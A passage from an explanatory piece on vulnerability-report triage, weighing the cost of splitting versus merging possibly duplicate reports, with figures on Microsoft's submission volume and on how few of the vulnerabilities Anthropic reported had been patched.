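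Splitting every doubtful case isn't safe either, because reviewers have limited time. Ellis cites a Microsoft talk saying that the company receives about 10,000 submissions a month, of which 24% need no fix. An engineer needs at least an hour to show that a reported problem doesn't exist, so these submissions alone take at least 2,400 hours a month. Ellis argues that queues designed never to miss a real bug can't handle that volume.

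Anthropic warns that duplicates can also make engineers stop reading reports, including reports of flaws that need immediate repair. By November 2, maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them. When a queue is that long, a false split can delay the repair of another failure. $R$ then includes that delay as well as the extra review, so the developer should merge two reports at a lower probability that they describe the same failure.
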